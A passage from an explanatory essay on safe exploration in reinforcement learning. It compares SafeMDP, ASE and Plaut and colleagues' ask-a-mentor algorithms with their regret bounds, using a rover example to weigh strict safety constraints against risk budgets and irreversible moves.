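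The criticism applies to SafeMDP, which has no task and maps everything it can certify. It applies only partly to ASE, which uses the task to decide what to practise and whose theorem accounts for bad steps made during learning. Expanding first is also less wasteful when the operator plans to give the same rover many tasks, because the rover can use the same map for all of them.

### Asking a supervisor

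A supervisor can replace both closure and the ability to return if the agent knows when to ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor. Each step's payoff is the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving the whole run. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

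Their impossibility result shows how small errors can add up even when similar situations call for similar actions. At each step, the agent sees a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses one of two actions. The range consists of many short sections, each with its own correct action, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one. A wrong action does little harm, because the payoffs change gradually and both actions are perfectly safe at the border between sections.

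In a run of a million steps divided into 10,000 sections, an agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 90% of the sections without a question. It has to guess in those sections, so it is wrong on at least 45% of its steps on average. A single wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, but the agent's chance of surviving the whole run is roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive. To do better in such a world, the agent would have to ask about most of the sections, and a longer run can have many more sections.

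Plaut and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a known class of limited complexity. Their algorithm's regret, the total extra chance of catastrophe over the run, then goes to zero as the run gets longer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret after T steps is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

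That algorithm only avoids catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues also prove that the agent gets nearly as much reward as the mentor, in worlds with infinitely many states, irreversible moves and no resets. They compare the agent's reward with what the mentor would get by acting alone from the same starting place. An agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven therefore falls further behind at every later step.

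The agent continually predicts what the mentor would do. It finds the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the predicted action. If this state is more than ε away, the agent asks again and follows the answer. Otherwise it acts on its prediction. It also asks roughly k questions at random times to improve its predictions.

The agent makes roughly T/k wrong predictions in familiar territory, ignoring logarithms. Each costs at most Lε, where L measures how quickly advice becomes unreliable with distance. The algorithm uses

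k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)),

so the total extra risk is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). An irreversible mistake can spoil at most T steps of reward, so the regret is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The number of questions is of the same order.

The table shows the resulting share of steps on which the agent asks for help, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
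|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

For a robot arm with seven joints, the positions and speeds alone take 14 dimensions. The theorem still guarantees that the arm will become self-sufficient, but this would take longer than an operator's lifetime. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely better than constant supervision when n is large. They suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover every kind of situation.

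The agent also has to measure distances between states perfectly. If its description of the bridge omits ice, the agent can't tell an icy bridge from the dry one it has already asked about, so it crosses without asking.

The guarantee depends on how good the mentor is, so if the mentor sometimes wrecks rovers, the agent will too. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result by Kosoy (2019) in which the agent can outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result assumes finitely many states and possible worlds.

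### Going where there is no way back

A mentor can send the agent to Heaven, even though there is no way to return from there. An agent that requires a certified way back would have to refuse. To make an irreversible move like this on its own judgement, an agent needs evidence that staying in the new state is better than anything it gives up.

Suppose the way down from the ridge leads to a valley where waiting earns 0.6 at every step. From the ridge, going down is worth 5.4 and taking the bridge is worth 4.74, so a rover that knows both values should go down. But the valley may have a safe exit, not yet certified, that leads somewhere better. The valley would then be a false island, where every step adds a mistake to a PAC-MDP count. To keep the count bounded, the rover has to show before it goes down that the valley has no safe exit.

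Proving this takes much more evidence than proving a return. The agent can prove a return with one certified route, but to rule out every exit it has to check every action in the valley that might lead out. It must follow each possible way out until it can show that no safe policy continues from there. In a valley with 50 states and five actions in each, it may have to check 250 state-action pairs, and more beyond the valley's edge.

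It may also have nowhere to learn about these pairs. Roderick and colleagues assume close analogues only for pairs on a safe path back to known ground. The pairs that make an exit unsafe are not on such a path, so the assumption doesn't guarantee any analogues to practice on. This is a good reason for Roderick and colleagues to exclude all islands from the benchmark, including the profitable ones.

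When rewards are known, the rover sometimes doesn't need to search for exits. If waiting in the valley earns 1 at every step, the highest possible reward, no exit can lead to anything better. Every action on the ridge earns 0, so no plan from the ridge can be worth more than 9, which is what going down is worth. The rover then only has to certify that the descent leads to the valley and that it can wait there unharmed.

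The valley with reward 0.6 shows that the difficulty comes partly from how the benchmark scores the agent. Measured from the ridge, descending into the valley is worth 0.66 more than taking the bridge, regardless of any exits the rover has overlooked. An overlooked exit counts as an endless series of mistakes only if the benchmark restarts the score from the valley. A designer who scores the whole run could let the rover commit to the valley as soon as the worst plausible value of staying there exceeds the best plausible value of every alternative. Under this rule, the rover gives up later opportunities, but the valley must still be closed and harmless.

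### Which tasks need the strict version

Roderick and colleagues defend strictness with examples from health care and self-driving cars, where one dangerous action can be catastrophic. They object to a fixed risk per step because it adds up over a long run. This objection does not apply to a lifetime budget, which limits the total risk.

Another argument for strictness is that it can require much less data. Given that τ = 0.1, the rover can find out in 85 tries, with 99.9% confidence, which of the seven states are possible outcomes of a manoeuvre. To use a risk budget well, it also needs to estimate how likely the bad outcomes are. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a failure rate to within one percentage point with the same confidence takes about 38,000 tries. Each of these tries may fail, so the rover needs a harmless copy to practise on.

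An advantage of a budget is that the designer does not need to know τ. Suppose the rover's mission involves 1,000 crossings of the bridge, and its operator accepts a 5% risk in total. The risk per crossing must then be at most 1 in 20,000. About 138,000 practice crossings without a slip establish this with 99.9% confidence, whatever the smallest transition probability is. Without τ, no amount of practice could show that the bridge is safe forever. For a mission of known length, the designer can therefore rely on more practice instead of an assumption that nobody can check, although the analogy between the two bridges still has to be right.

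Strict closure and return suit a single machine that has to work for years, can practise somewhere harmless and cannot be replaced. They also suit tasks where the people at risk have not agreed to any budget. A budget makes more sense for a fleet of cheap drones, where each loss has a price, or when every action carries some risk and the strict safe set is therefore empty.

A backup policy is most useful where engineers already have a slow but reliable controller and can reset the machine, as in a laboratory or on a test track. Asking a person for help suits slow decisions with few relevant variables. It is feasible for a rover that can wait for an answer from Earth, but not for a race car that makes 60 decisions per second.

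One-way moves are sometimes the purpose of a mission. A probe built to land on a planet usually can't take off again, and a requirement to return would keep it in orbit. Its designers can study the landing site beforehand and make the decision to land themselves. Similarly, a rover could stay within a closed and communicating set for its daily driving and leave decisions about any descent it can't reverse to its operators.
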